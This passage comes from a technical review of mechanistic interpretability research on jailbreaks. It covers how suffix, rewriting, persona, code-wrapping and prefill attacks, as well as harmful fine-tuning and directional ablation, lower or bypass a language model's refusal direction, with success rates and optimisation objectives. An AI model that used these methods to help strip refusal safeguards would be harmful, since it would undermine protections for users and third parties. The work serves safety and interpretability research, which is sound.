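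Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text.

The researchers took the ten features in each layer that were closest to the refusal direction, then kept the 20 with the largest estimated effect on whether the answer starts with a refusal. They did this for each of seven categories of harmful request. They called the features that appeared in all seven categories "refusal features" (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) and treated the others as features for particular kinds of harm.

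The attacks came from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests reworded to look innocent. About 70% of them succeeded on each model. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the requests in openly harmful terms and kept the pairs in which the model refused the openly harmful version. This excluded requests that the model would have answered without an attack. The table shows how much lower the average feature activation was with the attack than without it.

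| Model | Outcome of the attack | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Succeeded | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Succeeded | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Failed | 10% | 5% |

In both models, activation of the refusal features fell about four times as much in successful attacks as in failed ones. This comparison is better evidence than a drop in successful attacks alone, but the successful and failed attacks were on different requests, so some of the gap could come from the requests themselves or from how far GPT-4o had to change the wording. In Llama, successful attacks left 60% of the refusal-feature activation in place on average, so a jailbreak there doesn't need to remove most of it.

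They also trained a classifier on the refusal features to tell plain harmful requests from plain harmless ones, then ran it on successful attacks. It labelled 85% of the successful attacks on Gemma as harmless, but only 66% of those on Llama. So about a third of the successful attacks on Llama still had refusal features that looked more like those of a harmful request. These could be jailbreaks that didn't lower the signal, but the classifier also got 17% of plain requests to Llama wrong, and the features only approximate the refusal direction.

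A classifier trained on Llama's full activations labelled 97% of the same attacks as harmful, so the activations evidently still contained information that distinguished these requests from harmless ones, even when the refusal features had fallen.

### Which suffixes transfer

An optimised suffix often works on requests other than the one it was made for. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used this transfer to collect many successes and failures. They ran GCG on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, making 100 suffixes per request for Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B, and one per request for Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. They then tried the suffixes on other requests and had a language model judge the answers.

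For each pair of a request and a suffix, they calculated two quantities at the layer the refusal direction came from:

- Push: the projection without the suffix minus the projection with it.
- Orthogonal shift: the length of whatever change remains after removing the part along the refusal direction.

In the earlier example, the attack that moves (4, 3, 0) to (1, −1, 12) has a push of 5 and an orthogonal shift of 12.

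For each model, Ball and colleagues plotted the three most successful and three least successful suffixes. The best suffixes greatly reduced the cosine similarity with the refusal direction, and the worst ones barely changed it. The same search produced all six, so the difference isn't just the effect of adding strange text.

They also used logistic regression to predict whether each suffix would succeed on each request. Each coefficient below is the change in the log-odds of success when a quantity rises by one standard deviation, so a coefficient of 1.21 multiplies the odds by about 3.4. The joint regression also includes the projection before the suffix was added and the interactions between the quantities.

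| Model | Push, alone | Orthogonal shift, alone | Push, joint | Orthogonal shift, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.21 | 0.97 | 2.46 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.53 | 2.00 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Vicuna 13B | −0.05 | 0.29 | 1.12 | 0.27 |

Push has the larger coefficient in every joint regression, though the difference is small in Llama 2. Changes orthogonal to the refusal direction also predict success in all four models, which wouldn't happen if a suffix only had to lower the projection.

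Vicuna seems to be an exception when push is considered alone, plausibly because two effects cancel out. Requests with a higher starting projection tend to have a larger push, since their projection has further to fall, but they are also harder to jailbreak. Once the regression accounts for the starting projection, push predicts success in Vicuna as well. This fits the idea that success depends on the final projection, which is the starting projection minus the push.

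Ball and colleagues tested whether the starting value matters by having Vicuna rephrase each request ten times. Rephrasings with a higher projection were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. The regressions also predict individual outcomes poorly, with pseudo-R² values (a rough measure of fit) between 0.07 and 0.28. The analyses for the two small models each cover 800,000 pairs, but these reuse the same 10,000 suffixes and at most 100 requests, so the very high statistical significance is probably exaggerated.

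The pattern mostly held when the researchers moved suffixes from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. When they moved suffixes from Qwen to Llama 3.2, so few attacks succeeded that none of the quantities had a statistically significant effect.

### Restoring the projection

A larger drop among successful attacks still doesn't prove that the drop causes success. Yu and colleagues used restoration to test whether it does, in four steps:

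1. Take the prompts from the four attacks that successfully jailbroke the model.
2. Run the original harmful requests without the attacks and calculate their average projection m at each layer.
3. Run the attacked prompts again, replacing the projection at each layer with m.
4. Let the model answer, and have the HarmBench classifier judge whether the answer is harmful help.

The edit in the third step is:

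x′ = x − (u · x) u + m u

The first two terms perform directional ablation, and the last one adds the average back. In the three-dimensional example, m is 4.8 and the attacked activation is (1, −1, 12), which has a projection of −0.2. Restoration changes the activation to (4, 3, 12). This returns the projection to its original value but keeps the 12 that the attack added in the third dimension.

Yu and colleagues report that restoration "effectively disables all attacks". They chart the success rates before and after but don't give the numbers in the text. Their separate evaluation gives an idea of how strong the attacks were before restoration. GCG succeeded on 27.1% of requests to Llama-3 8B, 63.5% to Mistral and 61.4% to Gemma, while PAIR succeeded on 29.9%, 69.7% and 38.4% respectively.

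Unlike the addition experiments on ordinary prompts, the restoration experiments show that a high projection stops harmful answers even during an attack, at least for the attacks tested. If an attack had disabled the link between the refusal direction and refusal, restoring the projection should have made no difference.

### What restoration does not settle

However, a high projection can make a model refuse even a harmless question about yoga, so restoring the projection would presumably make it refuse an attacked request too, whatever the attack did to the model. For example, a suffix might draw the model's attention away from the harmful words, so that it processes the prompt much as it would a harmless one and the projection is low as a result. Raising the projection would stop the attack, but the change in attention would have caused the jailbreak, with the lower projection as a later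 step in the same process.

This matters more for explaining how an attack works than for deciding whether it needs a low projection. In the example, the attack would have failed if the projection had stayed high. But if restoration raises the projection above the value the request originally had, it can also make a drop look necessary when it wasn't.

The model described earlier refuses whenever p − q is greater than 2, where p is the projection and q is a signal that the request looks legitimate. Suppose a request starts with p = 5 and q = 0, and an attack raises q to 4 but also happens to lower p to 4.

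| Case | p | q | p − q | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 4 | 4 | 0 | Answers |
| Attack, with p reset to this request's own value | 5 | 4 | 1 | Answers |
| Attack, with p reset to an average of 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | Refuses |

Resetting p to 5 correctly shows that the attack didn't need the small drop in p, while resetting it to 7 wrongly suggests that it did. Yu and colleagues reset the projection to an average over many requests, so some requests end up with a higher projection than they had before the attack. Their method also fixes the projection at each layer, which stops later layers from lowering it again, as they normally might.

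Mistral can serve as a rough check because it gave harmful help on 41.1% of plain requests in the separate evaluation. If restoration only undid the attacks, Mistral should still answer a fair share of the restored prompts. A success rate near zero would mean that restoration also blocks answers Mistral would have given without an attack. Using each request's own projection instead of the average would avoid this problem.

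One useful control would be to put harmless requests in the same templates and suffixes and raise their projection onto the refusal direction to the same harmful-request average. If the model still answered these requests while refusing the harmful ones, restoration would be bringing back a response specific to harmful requests. If it refused both, restoration would be causing refusal regardless of the request, and the experiment would show only that it can still do so inside an attack.

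The other control moves each activation the same distance in a random direction. An optimised suffix depends on a precise combination of tokens, so almost any disturbance to the activations might break it. If random changes also stopped the attacks, the result would have little to do with the refusal direction.

None of the studies described above reports either control. Yu and colleagues' closest experiment to a random control used plain requests that the models refused. They compared how pushes along the refusal direction and 99 random pushes of equal length changed the model's preference for refusing over complying. Refusal directions from the last few layers came close to the worst case. This suggests that the refusal direction affects that preference more than a typical random direction does, but the experiment involved no attacks and no restoration.

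They also checked whether restoration damages the models in general, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten. The scores hardly changed. Llama-3 8B's score, for instance, fell from 65.9 to 65.5 on MMLU and from 7.24 to 7.07 on MT-Bench.

The unchanged MT-Bench scores are surprising if the edit was restoration. Most of the questions are harmless, and setting the projection to the harmful average should make a model refuse many of them, which would sharply lower its score. If the figures are for restoration, they are evidence against the worry that it causes refusal regardless of the request. But the table uses Yu and colleagues' label for ablation, which lowers the projection, while the text refers to the restoration formula. It is therefore unclear which edit they tested, though only ablation would be expected to leave the scores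 unchanged. Either way, they tested the questions without an attack around them.

The HarmBench classifier also can't distinguish a renewed refusal from rambling. A model that scores well on ordinary questions may still answer attacked prompts incoherently.

### The smallest change that brings refusal back

Restoration makes the same edit to every attacked prompt. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) instead start from a single successful jailbreak and look for the fewest changes that would make the model refuse it. Their method, LOCA, compares the jailbreak with the original request, which the model refuses.

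The two prompts usually have different lengths, so LOCA first pairs up their tokens. It repeats or skips tokens of the original request until the lengths match, and pairs the closing template tokens one to one. It then considers every combination of a token in the jailbreak and a sparse-autoencoder feature v in one layer, and estimates the effect of giving the jailbreak the value that the original has:

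estimated effect = (g · v) × ((x_original − x_jailbreak) · v)

Here g is the gradient of the mismatch between the model's predictions for the first word of its answers to the two prompts. The first factor is how quickly the mismatch changes as the activation moves along v, and the second is how far the activation would have to move. LOCA makes the change with the largest estimated reduction in the mismatch, then recalculates and repeats.

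Kumar and Ahuja took their jailbreaks from a collection of 10,800 attacks made with 35 methods. In Llama-3.1 8B, LOCA needed an average of six to eight changes in the early layers to restore the first token of the original refusal. In Gemma-3 27B, it needed about nine and succeeded reliably only from around layer 36 onwards. Two earlier methods that they adapted for comparison, including one from Yeo and colleagues, usually failed even after 20 changes.

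LOCA avoids some of the problems with restoration. It takes its new values from the same request without the attack, rather than from an average that could overshoot. It also changes only a few features at a few tokens, whereas restoration overrides the refusal direction at each layer. The failures of the two earlier methods show that not every set of 20 changes stops a jailbreak, but those changes weren't random, so they aren't a proper control.

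In one example, an AutoDAN prompt made Llama explain how to get firearms illegally. LOCA needed only two changes in layer 11 to restore refusal. It increased a feature that responds to harmful requests, at a template token just before the answer, and reduced a feature that responds to harmless requests for code, at a punctuation mark in the prompt. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the attack had both weakened a signal of harm and made the request resemble an ordinary programming request. In layer 3, LOCA needed five changes, most of which reduced features associated with harmless text.

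So lowering a signal for harm or refusal may be only part of what makes a jailbreak succeed. However, the changes that reverse a jailbreak needn't be the opposite of the ones that caused it, and a different set might reverse it equally well. Features are also hard to interpret. The last of the five changes in layer 3 triggered refusal even though it increased a feature for harmless questions, and Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misread that feature.

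LOCA also counts a refusal as restored when the first token of the answer matches. This criterion is close to what the method is built to optimise, and the researchers acknowledge that the first token is sometimes misleading.

This result has two possible explanations. The few changes in early layers may raise the projection onto the refusal direction later in the model, in which case LOCA has found how the attack lowered it. Or they may restore refusal while the projection stays low, which would mean that refusal on these prompts doesn't require a high projection. Measuring the projection before and after each change would distinguish the two. The location of LOCA's changes slightly favours the first explanation. In Llama's early layers it mostly picks tokens in the request, and by the middle layers it increasingly picks the template tokens at the end, where researchers usually find the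 refusal direction.

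## Jailbreaks that succeed while the refusal direction stays high

PAIR, the attack that keeps rewriting the request, is the main candidate for a text jailbreak that doesn't need a low refusal signal. *HARC* reports that successful PAIR prompts activate the refusal direction and suppress a separate direction that tracks harmfulness. But both Yu and colleagues and Coalson and Hong found that PAIR lowers the refusal direction.

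### The harmfulness direction

Zhao and colleagues calculate two differences between average activations, each at its own token:

- Harmfulness direction: (mean on harmful requests) − (mean on harmless requests), at the last token of the request.
- Refusal direction: (mean on refused requests) − (mean on accepted requests), at the last token of the whole prompt.

In Llama-2 7B, the cosine similarity between the two directions averages about 0.1. For comparison, the average similarity between a request's activations and the refusal direction is 0.57 for refused requests and −0.14 for accepted ones.

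Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3 8B, adding each at its best layer produced refusals 94% of the time for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama-2 and Qwen2.

To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". When they added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests in Qwen2 7B, the answers changed from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

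"No" is also a typical way to start a refusal, so the refusal direction might make that word more likely regardless of what the model represents about harm. The test is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction contains no information about harm.

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether jailbroken models still represent a request as harmful. They compared the activation at the last token of the request with the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and averaged this comparison over all layers. The table shows the share of successful jailbreaks whose activations were still closer to the harmful average.

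| Model | Optimised suffixes | Persuasive rewordings | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Suffixes nearly always left the harmfulness signal in place, while persuasive rewordings often removed it. For suffixes and templates, the equivalent measure of refusal at the end of the prompt generally fell on the side of accepted requests. These attacks therefore show that a jailbreak can succeed without making the model represent a harmful request as harmless, but they don't show that one can succeed without lowering the refusal signal.

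Zhao and colleagues list a 2024 study led by Sarah Ball among several that found low similarity between jailbreak prompts and the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. They also say the study assumed that this direction represents harmfulness. If they are right about what the last token represents, the 2024 result supports the claim that jailbreaks usually lower refusal, but we can infer little from it about whether the models still recognised the harm.

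### HARC's measurements

*HARC* extends this comparison to three attacks on Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. DAN asks the model to play a persona that has no rules, PAIR rewrites the request, and CodeAttack hides it inside a programming task. The study takes its directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, with the harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and the refusal direction at a template token after it. It then projects successful attack prompts onto both. In layer 27 of Llama, the results were:

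| Attack | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Negative | Active |
| CodeAttack | Close to harmless prompts | Close to harmless prompts |

DAN and CodeAttack both fit the claim that a jailbreak must lower the refusal direction. Only PAIR looks like an exception, and *HARC* sometimes summarises its findings without allowing for it. In its list of contributions, *HARC* says that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt, which contradicts its own description of PAIR.

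The choice of layer is another reason for caution. The study uses layer 27 because the harmfulness and refusal directions are most distinct there, whereas they are closely aligned around layer 12. But Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers, so layer 27 is in the last fifth, which Arditi and colleagues excluded from their search as too close to the output. A prompt could score highly on the refusal direction at layer 27 without activating whatever causes refusal earlier in the model.

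*HARC* reports that the patterns are consistent across the layers where the directions are distinct. PAIR's harmfulness projection is negative in nearly every layer, and most negative in layers 0 to 4 and 28 to 32. The result for the first few layers is odd because activations there have had few layers in which to incorporate information from the rest of the prompt. They may mostly reflect the last token of the rewritten request.

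The results for Qwen are less clear. In one passage, PAIR has moderate to high values on both directions, but according to another, PAIR makes the harmfulness projection negative in both models. The two descriptions can't both be true of the same layer. If the first is correct, PAIR on Qwen would look like a weaker version of an ordinary harmful request, with no sharp split between harmfulness and refusal.

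### Why the findings on PAIR differ

The two studies with the most comparable measurements, both of which selected successful PAIR prompts, differ in several ways.

| | Yu and colleagues | HARC |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B | Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| Harmless examples | Alpaca instructions | UltraChat conversations |
| Layers | All | Mainly layer 27 in Llama |
| Token for the refusal direction | Last token of the user's turn | Template token after the request |
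| What it compares | Attacked prompts with the original requests | Attacked prompts with typical harmful and harmless prompts |

The last row may explain most of the conflict. Yu and colleagues measured how much the projection onto the refusal direction changed, whereas *HARC* describes how high it was. If PAIR roughly halved a request's projection but left it well above the harmless average, both would be correct.

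*HARC* reports that in Qwen, ordinary harmful prompts activate both directions strongly and PAIR prompts activate them at moderate to high values, which fits this explanation. Yu and colleagues' finding that restoration stopped PAIR also fits. If the projection had already been at the average for the original requests, restoration would have changed nothing and the attack should still have worked.

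The choice of token could also matter. Yu and colleagues describe theirs as the last token of the user's turn, which could mean the last word of the request or the template token that closes the turn. Zhao and colleagues read it as the last token of the whole prompt. But if it was instead the last token of the request, Yu and colleagues' "refusal" direction would be close to what *HARC* calls the harmfulness direction, and both studies would have found that PAIR lowers it.

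PAIR is a procedure for writing prompts, so two studies that use it don't test the same text. Some rewritings soften the request or change its content, and the share that do depends on the attacking model, the target model and the judge used to score success. The average projection onto the refusal direction could fall even if a few successful rewritings kept a high projection.

Coalson and Hong trained Llama-3 8B to refuse using several directions, then measured how attacks affected each one. PAIR and AutoDAN reduced the cosine similarity with the first two directions by 53% to 58%, yet PAIR succeeded on only 1.5% of requests and AutoDAN on none. Rewriting a request therefore lowers these similarities even when the attack fails. This makes it more likely that PAIR usually lowers the refusal direction, but it also makes a drop a poor predictor of whether the attack will work.

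The evidence suggests that PAIR usually lowers the refusal projection from its value on the original request, but not always to the level of a harmless request. If so, a jailbreak doesn't need a low projection, but it may still need a drop. Settling the question would require comparing the individual PAIR prompts that have the highest refusal projections with their original requests, in the same model and at the same token and layers. Resetting each prompt's projection to its value on the original request would then show whether the drop mattered.

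*HARC*'s three attacks also leave different traces, which fits earlier evidence from a much larger sample. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch et al., 2025) used 10,800 attempts with 35 attack methods to train probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether an attack will succeed. The probes transferred poorly to attack families absent from their training data. This counts against a single signature shared by all jailbreaks, but it isn't direct evidence that any of them leaves the refusal direction high. A probe uses whatever best separates successes from failures in its training data, and that may be specific to one family even if all the families also lower the refusal direction.

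### Answers that the attacker begins

Prefill attacks, which leave the request unchanged, are a clearer exception. The attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here is", and lets the model continue. This requires running the model oneself or using an interface that allows prefilling.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested this attack on four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. A probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt to score how harmful the request looked, from 0 to 1.

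| Model | Refusal, plain prompt | Refusal, answer begun | Average harm score when the model complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |

For Qwen2.5 1.5B, harmless prompts scored 0.055 on average. Kwon identified refusals by matching phrases but also checked a sample of 50 answers from this model. Of the 48 that weren't refusals, 45 contained harmful content, so phrase matching didn't create the effect.

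The attacker's words come after the prompt, so they could not have changed the prompt's activations or lowered the harm score. The probe shows that those activations contained a strong harm signal on the requests that the models went on to answer.

Kwon's probe measures a harm signal, not the refusal direction. The two may be similar, because Kwon trained the probe on harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the prompt, and Arditi and colleagues used almost the same comparison to define the refusal direction. But a probe of this kind can find a different direction from the difference between the average activations on the two sets of requests, so its score can't replace the projection onto the refusal direction.

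However, the conclusion about necessity doesn't depend on the probe. A prefill attack changes no prompt activations, so the projection onto the refusal direction at the end of the prompt stays the same. If it was high enough for the model to refuse the plain request, it is still that high when the model complies. A jailbreak therefore doesn't have to lower the refusal direction at the end of the prompt.

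This leaves open whether the refusal signal has to be low while the model writes its answer. Kwon tried to restore refusal by adding the harm direction at the answer tokens of Qwen2.5 1.5B. This worked on 48% of harmful prompts, compared with 14% for random directions of equal length. In a version that controlled the strength at each token, adding the direction over the first half of the measured answer tokens restored refusal on 42% of prompts, about the same as adding it throughout. Adding it over the second half restored refusal on only 6%, even at double strength.

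A larger edit worked better. Kwon averaged the model's activations early in its answers, separately for plain requests, which it refused, and for requests using the attack. Adding the difference between the two averages restored refusal on 74% of 100 new prompts, compared with none for a random vector of the same length. It raised refusal on harmless prompts only from 12% to 18%. In Phi-3-mini, the same procedure restored refusal on 69% of prompts.

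The 74% shows that the models can still refuse after an agreeable start, but not which part of the edit is responsible. The difference between the averages includes every dimension that separates an answer in progress from a refusal in progress, and the refusal direction could be a large or small part of it. Kwon also looked for a single direction that marks the decision to refuse. With a weaker opening phrase, the model refused 41 harmful requests and answered 29, and Kwon took the difference between the two groups' averages as the direction. Adding this direction during the full attack restored no refusals.

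The refusal signal is hard to measure in the answer because the attack changes the words there. At the start of the answer, the projection onto the harm direction was 2.80 without the attack and 0.22 with it. When Kwon began the answer with "Here's a fun fact:" instead, the projection was −0.82. The projection depends heavily on the words at that position, so the drop from 2.80 to 0.22 isn't good evidence that the attack suppressed a decision to refuse.

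### Suppressing refusal or continuing the text

A prefill attack might work by suppressing refusal or by exploiting language models' tendency to continue whatever text they are given. Kwon used a base model to distinguish between these explanations.

The experiment blocked attention from the early part of the answer to the words the attacker had supplied. A control removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt. In the chat version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, the block raised the refusal rate from 3% to 24%; with the control, it was 1%. In the base version, the block cut the share of answers with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In a base model with 7 billion parameters, the block cut that share from 68% to 30%, and with the control it was 66%.

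The base model had no trained refusal to suppress, yet its harmful answers depended on the supplied words in much the same way as the chat model's. Kwon concludes that the attack works mostly through ordinary text continuation. Chat training does have some effect, because when the block made agreeable words less likely, the chat model shifted about eight times as much probability to refusal words as the base model did.

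On this account, the attack can succeed without lowering the refusal direction, as long as the agreeable opening has more influence on the next word. The account may depend on model size, because the attack left 24% of refusals in place in Qwen2.5 7B and 15% in a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model. Harm signals also seem to matter when the two influences are close in strength. With the weaker opening phrase, the harm score was somewhat better than chance at predicting which requests the model would refuse.

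*HARC* also reports some evidence of refusal signals during harmful answers. It computes a second refusal direction from the first 32 tokens of the answer by subtracting the average activation for harmful answers from the average for refusals. Successful DAN and PAIR attacks activated this direction strongly while the model was complying. However, the study measured each type of prompt at the token where its signal peaked, so the result shows that the signal appears at some point in the answer, but not that it is high when the model generates its first word.

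### Questions that ask for a single letter

Restricting how the model may answer sometimes changes the refusal direction. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1 8B multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model almost never refused when it had to choose from A, B, C and D, but it often refused the same questions when they were asked without the options.

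The instruction to give a letter is part of the prompt, so unlike a prefill, it can change the prompt's activations. In layer 11, the activations for questions that the model refused in most open-ended runs had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. For the multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the similarity was about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. This supports the usual pattern, in which refusal disappears as similarity to the refusal direction drops.

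Epifantsev and colleagues also disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the choice of letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. So choosing a letter seems to compete with refusing, although most of the preference for the letter remained.

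The study provides only limited evidence about jailbreaks. A correct letter reveals some hazardous knowledge but is much less useful than a written explanation, and a harm judge might not count it as harmful. The measurements are also cosine similarities, so the extra text in a multiple-choice prompt could have lowered them without removing the refusal signal. In Qwen3 8B, both versions of the questions had similarities near zero, and Epifantsev and colleagues treat that result as only suggestive.

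Llama refused the open-ended questions most of the time at a similarity of 0.11 to 0.12, although a reference set of harmful prompts averaged about 0.34. Llama can therefore refuse a technical question at a similarity that would look heavily suppressed for a blatant request, so no single threshold for a "low" refusal signal is likely to work for every kind of request.

### Jailbreaks by changed weights

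An attacker who can change a model's weights can remove the refusal direction from them, as Arditi and colleagues did. The attacker can also fine-tune the model on harmful examples, which doesn't target the direction.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests that weren't in the training data, but the harmfulness signal at the end of each request hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues report similar results for the refusal representation, and suggest that fine-tuning mainly changes how the model responds and has little effect on how it represents the request.

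If the refusal signal does stay near its normal level, fine-tuning must have weakened its link to the response. Chat training seems to create this link, since base models already have the signal but don't refuse. A small amount of harmful fine-tuning may partly undo that link.

This is a different kind of exception from PAIR or a prefill, because the attacked model is no longer the one in which researchers showed that a high projection causes refusal. It also comes from narrow fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, and longer training might change the representation as well.

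### Where a necessity claim could still hold

The claim that a jailbreak must lower the projection onto the refusal direction is most defensible when the attack changes only the user's text, the model's weights stay fixed, and the projection is measured at the end of the prompt. PAIR on Llama-3.1 8B is the main possible exception, but it may turn out to lower the projection without reaching the level of harmless prompts. The stronger claim, that the projection must fall to that level, already looks doubtful.

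For prefill attacks, the claim that a jailbreak must lower the refusal direction can only apply to the answer tokens, where it may be trivially true. Activations in the last layers largely determine the next word, so a model about to write "Sure" will almost inevitably have a weaker signal for "I cannot" there. A low refusal signal in those layers would indicate little more than that the model is complying.

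A more informative test would measure the refusal projection in the middle layers at the first few answer tokens, where Kwon's edits had most of their effect. It would compare prefilled answers that turn into harmful help with answers that begin with the same words but turn back into refusals. Using the same opening words would avoid the problem with the "fun fact" opening, and a gap in the projection before the first word of the refusal would be evidence that the signal still matters after the prompt has ended.

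## What happens when text suffixes are optimised to lower the refusal direction

Most successful text attacks lower the refusal projection at the end of the prompt, and editing the activations to lower it usually stops refusal. An attacker could therefore search directly for a suffix that lowers this projection, instead of using the usual objective, which rewards agreeable openings such as "Sure". In most experiments that tried this, the suffixes removed refusal phrases from many answers, but far fewer of those answers helped with the harmful request.

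### A suffix with no measurable refusal signal

Arditi and colleagues had found that a successful suffix makes the activations of harmful prompts resemble those of harmless ones along the refusal direction. In *Exploring the use of Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks*, the pseudonymous Le magicien quantique (2024) asked whether, conversely, any suffix that removes the refusal signal would be a jailbreak. The optimisation minimised the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and an activation in layer 15 of Qwen 1.8B.

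One harmful request started with a cosine similarity of 0.48 to the refusal direction. Adjusting a short suffix by hand lowered it to 0.08, but the model still refused. An automated search then found one suffix with a similarity of −0.00014 and another with −0.05, the lowest value in the project. The model refused with both suffixes, and none of the others from the search jailbroke it.

Repeating a meaningless token after the request also lowered the cosine similarity, and again the model kept refusing. An increase in the activation's norm can lower the cosine by itself, but the norm would have to grow sixfold to explain the whole drop from 0.48 to 0.08, so the projection onto the refusal direction probably shrank too. A larger norm can't explain the cosine of zero for the last two suffixes, because it means the projection was also zero where the search measured it.

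Le magicien quantique suggests that a cosine near zero may not mean much, since almost any two vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in a 2,000-dimensional space, for example, typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A suffix can therefore bring the cosine to zero without bringing the prompt's activations close to those of ordinary harmless requests.

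The project covered one small model and very few requests, so it can't show how often such suffixes fail, and its author warns against firm conclusions. But one repeatable refusal is enough to refute the claim that a low value at that layer always produces a jailbreak. In later work, the same author optimised suffixes to target larger regions of activation space and reported high success rates on several small models. Akar rescored that work's outputs with the HarmBench classifier and found substantially lower rates, which Akar attributes to the choice of judge.

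### Lowering the projection in five different places

A search that targets one activation may fail because it leaves the signal intact elsewhere. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* tests this on Llama-2 7B, using the refusal direction from the last token in layer 14. Its five objectives are to minimise:

- Single: the squared projection at the last token in layer 14.
- Negative: the projection itself at the same place, so that values below zero count as better still.
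- Layer: the average squared projection over all tokens in layer 14.
- Token: the average squared projection over all layers at the last token.
- All: the average squared projection over all layers and all tokens.

For each objective, the researchers optimised one suffix for 200 steps on a set of training requests, then tested it on new requests. The table gives the share of answers that count as successes under each score. The ordinary objective rewards an agreeable opening.

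| Method | Refusal-phrase score | Llama Guard | HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary objective | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Token | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Layer | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Negative | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Single | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| All | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Directional ablation | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Suffixes optimised with the broadest objective avoided refusal phrases almost as often as ablation did. However, the HarmBench judge classified the answers as harmful help on only 1% of requests, compared with 62% for ablation. At least 90% of the answers with these suffixes therefore contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful help that the judge recognised. Some of these answers may be refusals that used different wording, because 39% of answers had no refusal phrase even without a suffix, and neither judge classified any of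 those as harmful.

The ranking of the objectives also depends on the scoring method. The All objective ranks first by refusal phrases and by Llama Guard, but by the HarmBench judge, Single ranks first and All ranks below Negative. The differences between the HarmBench scores are tiny. On 100 requests, for example, scores of 0.04 and 0.01 would mean four harmful answers versus one.

An earlier abstract of the same work, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, reports that suppressing refusal at a single layer and token works better than suppressing it everywhere, and concludes that models represent refusal in one place. The abstract of *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, published in June 2026, reports the opposite and concludes that the representation is spread across the model. The table could support either ranking,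 depending on which score is used, although the earlier abstract gives no figures and may be based on different runs.

Even if the broad objective clearly worked better, that wouldn't show that refusal is spread out. The researchers acknowledge that a broad objective may work better simply because it gives the search more information about which tokens to change.

The low judged scores are also weak evidence that lowering the projection through text doesn't work. The ordinary objective scored zero too, yet earlier work with longer searches used it to jailbreak this model on 88% of requests. So 200 steps were probably too few to find a good suffix for any objective. The results don't include the projection that each suffix reached, so we can't tell whether a suffix failed to lower it or lowered it without jailbreaking the model.

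Ablation's success rate varies between studies, so the 62% is not a fixed ceiling either. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) reports a success rate of 0% for ablating a single direction in the same model on HarmBench requests. Arditi and colleagues reported higher rates, which varied widely with the system prompt. A fair comparison between a suffix and ablation must use the same requests, system prompt and judge.

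### Cases where the objective helps

An attacker can also keep the ordinary objective and add a reward for lowering the projection onto the refusal direction. The statistics on suffix transfer suggest that this should work. In a revised analysis that accounts for repeated requests and suffixes, Ball and colleagues found that push, the drop in projection that a suffix causes, predicts success in all four of their models, with coefficients from 1.06 to 3.61 in the joint regressions. The coefficients for the orthogonal shift, the change in other directions, are much smaller and now differ in sign between models, which weakens the earlier evidence that such changes also help.

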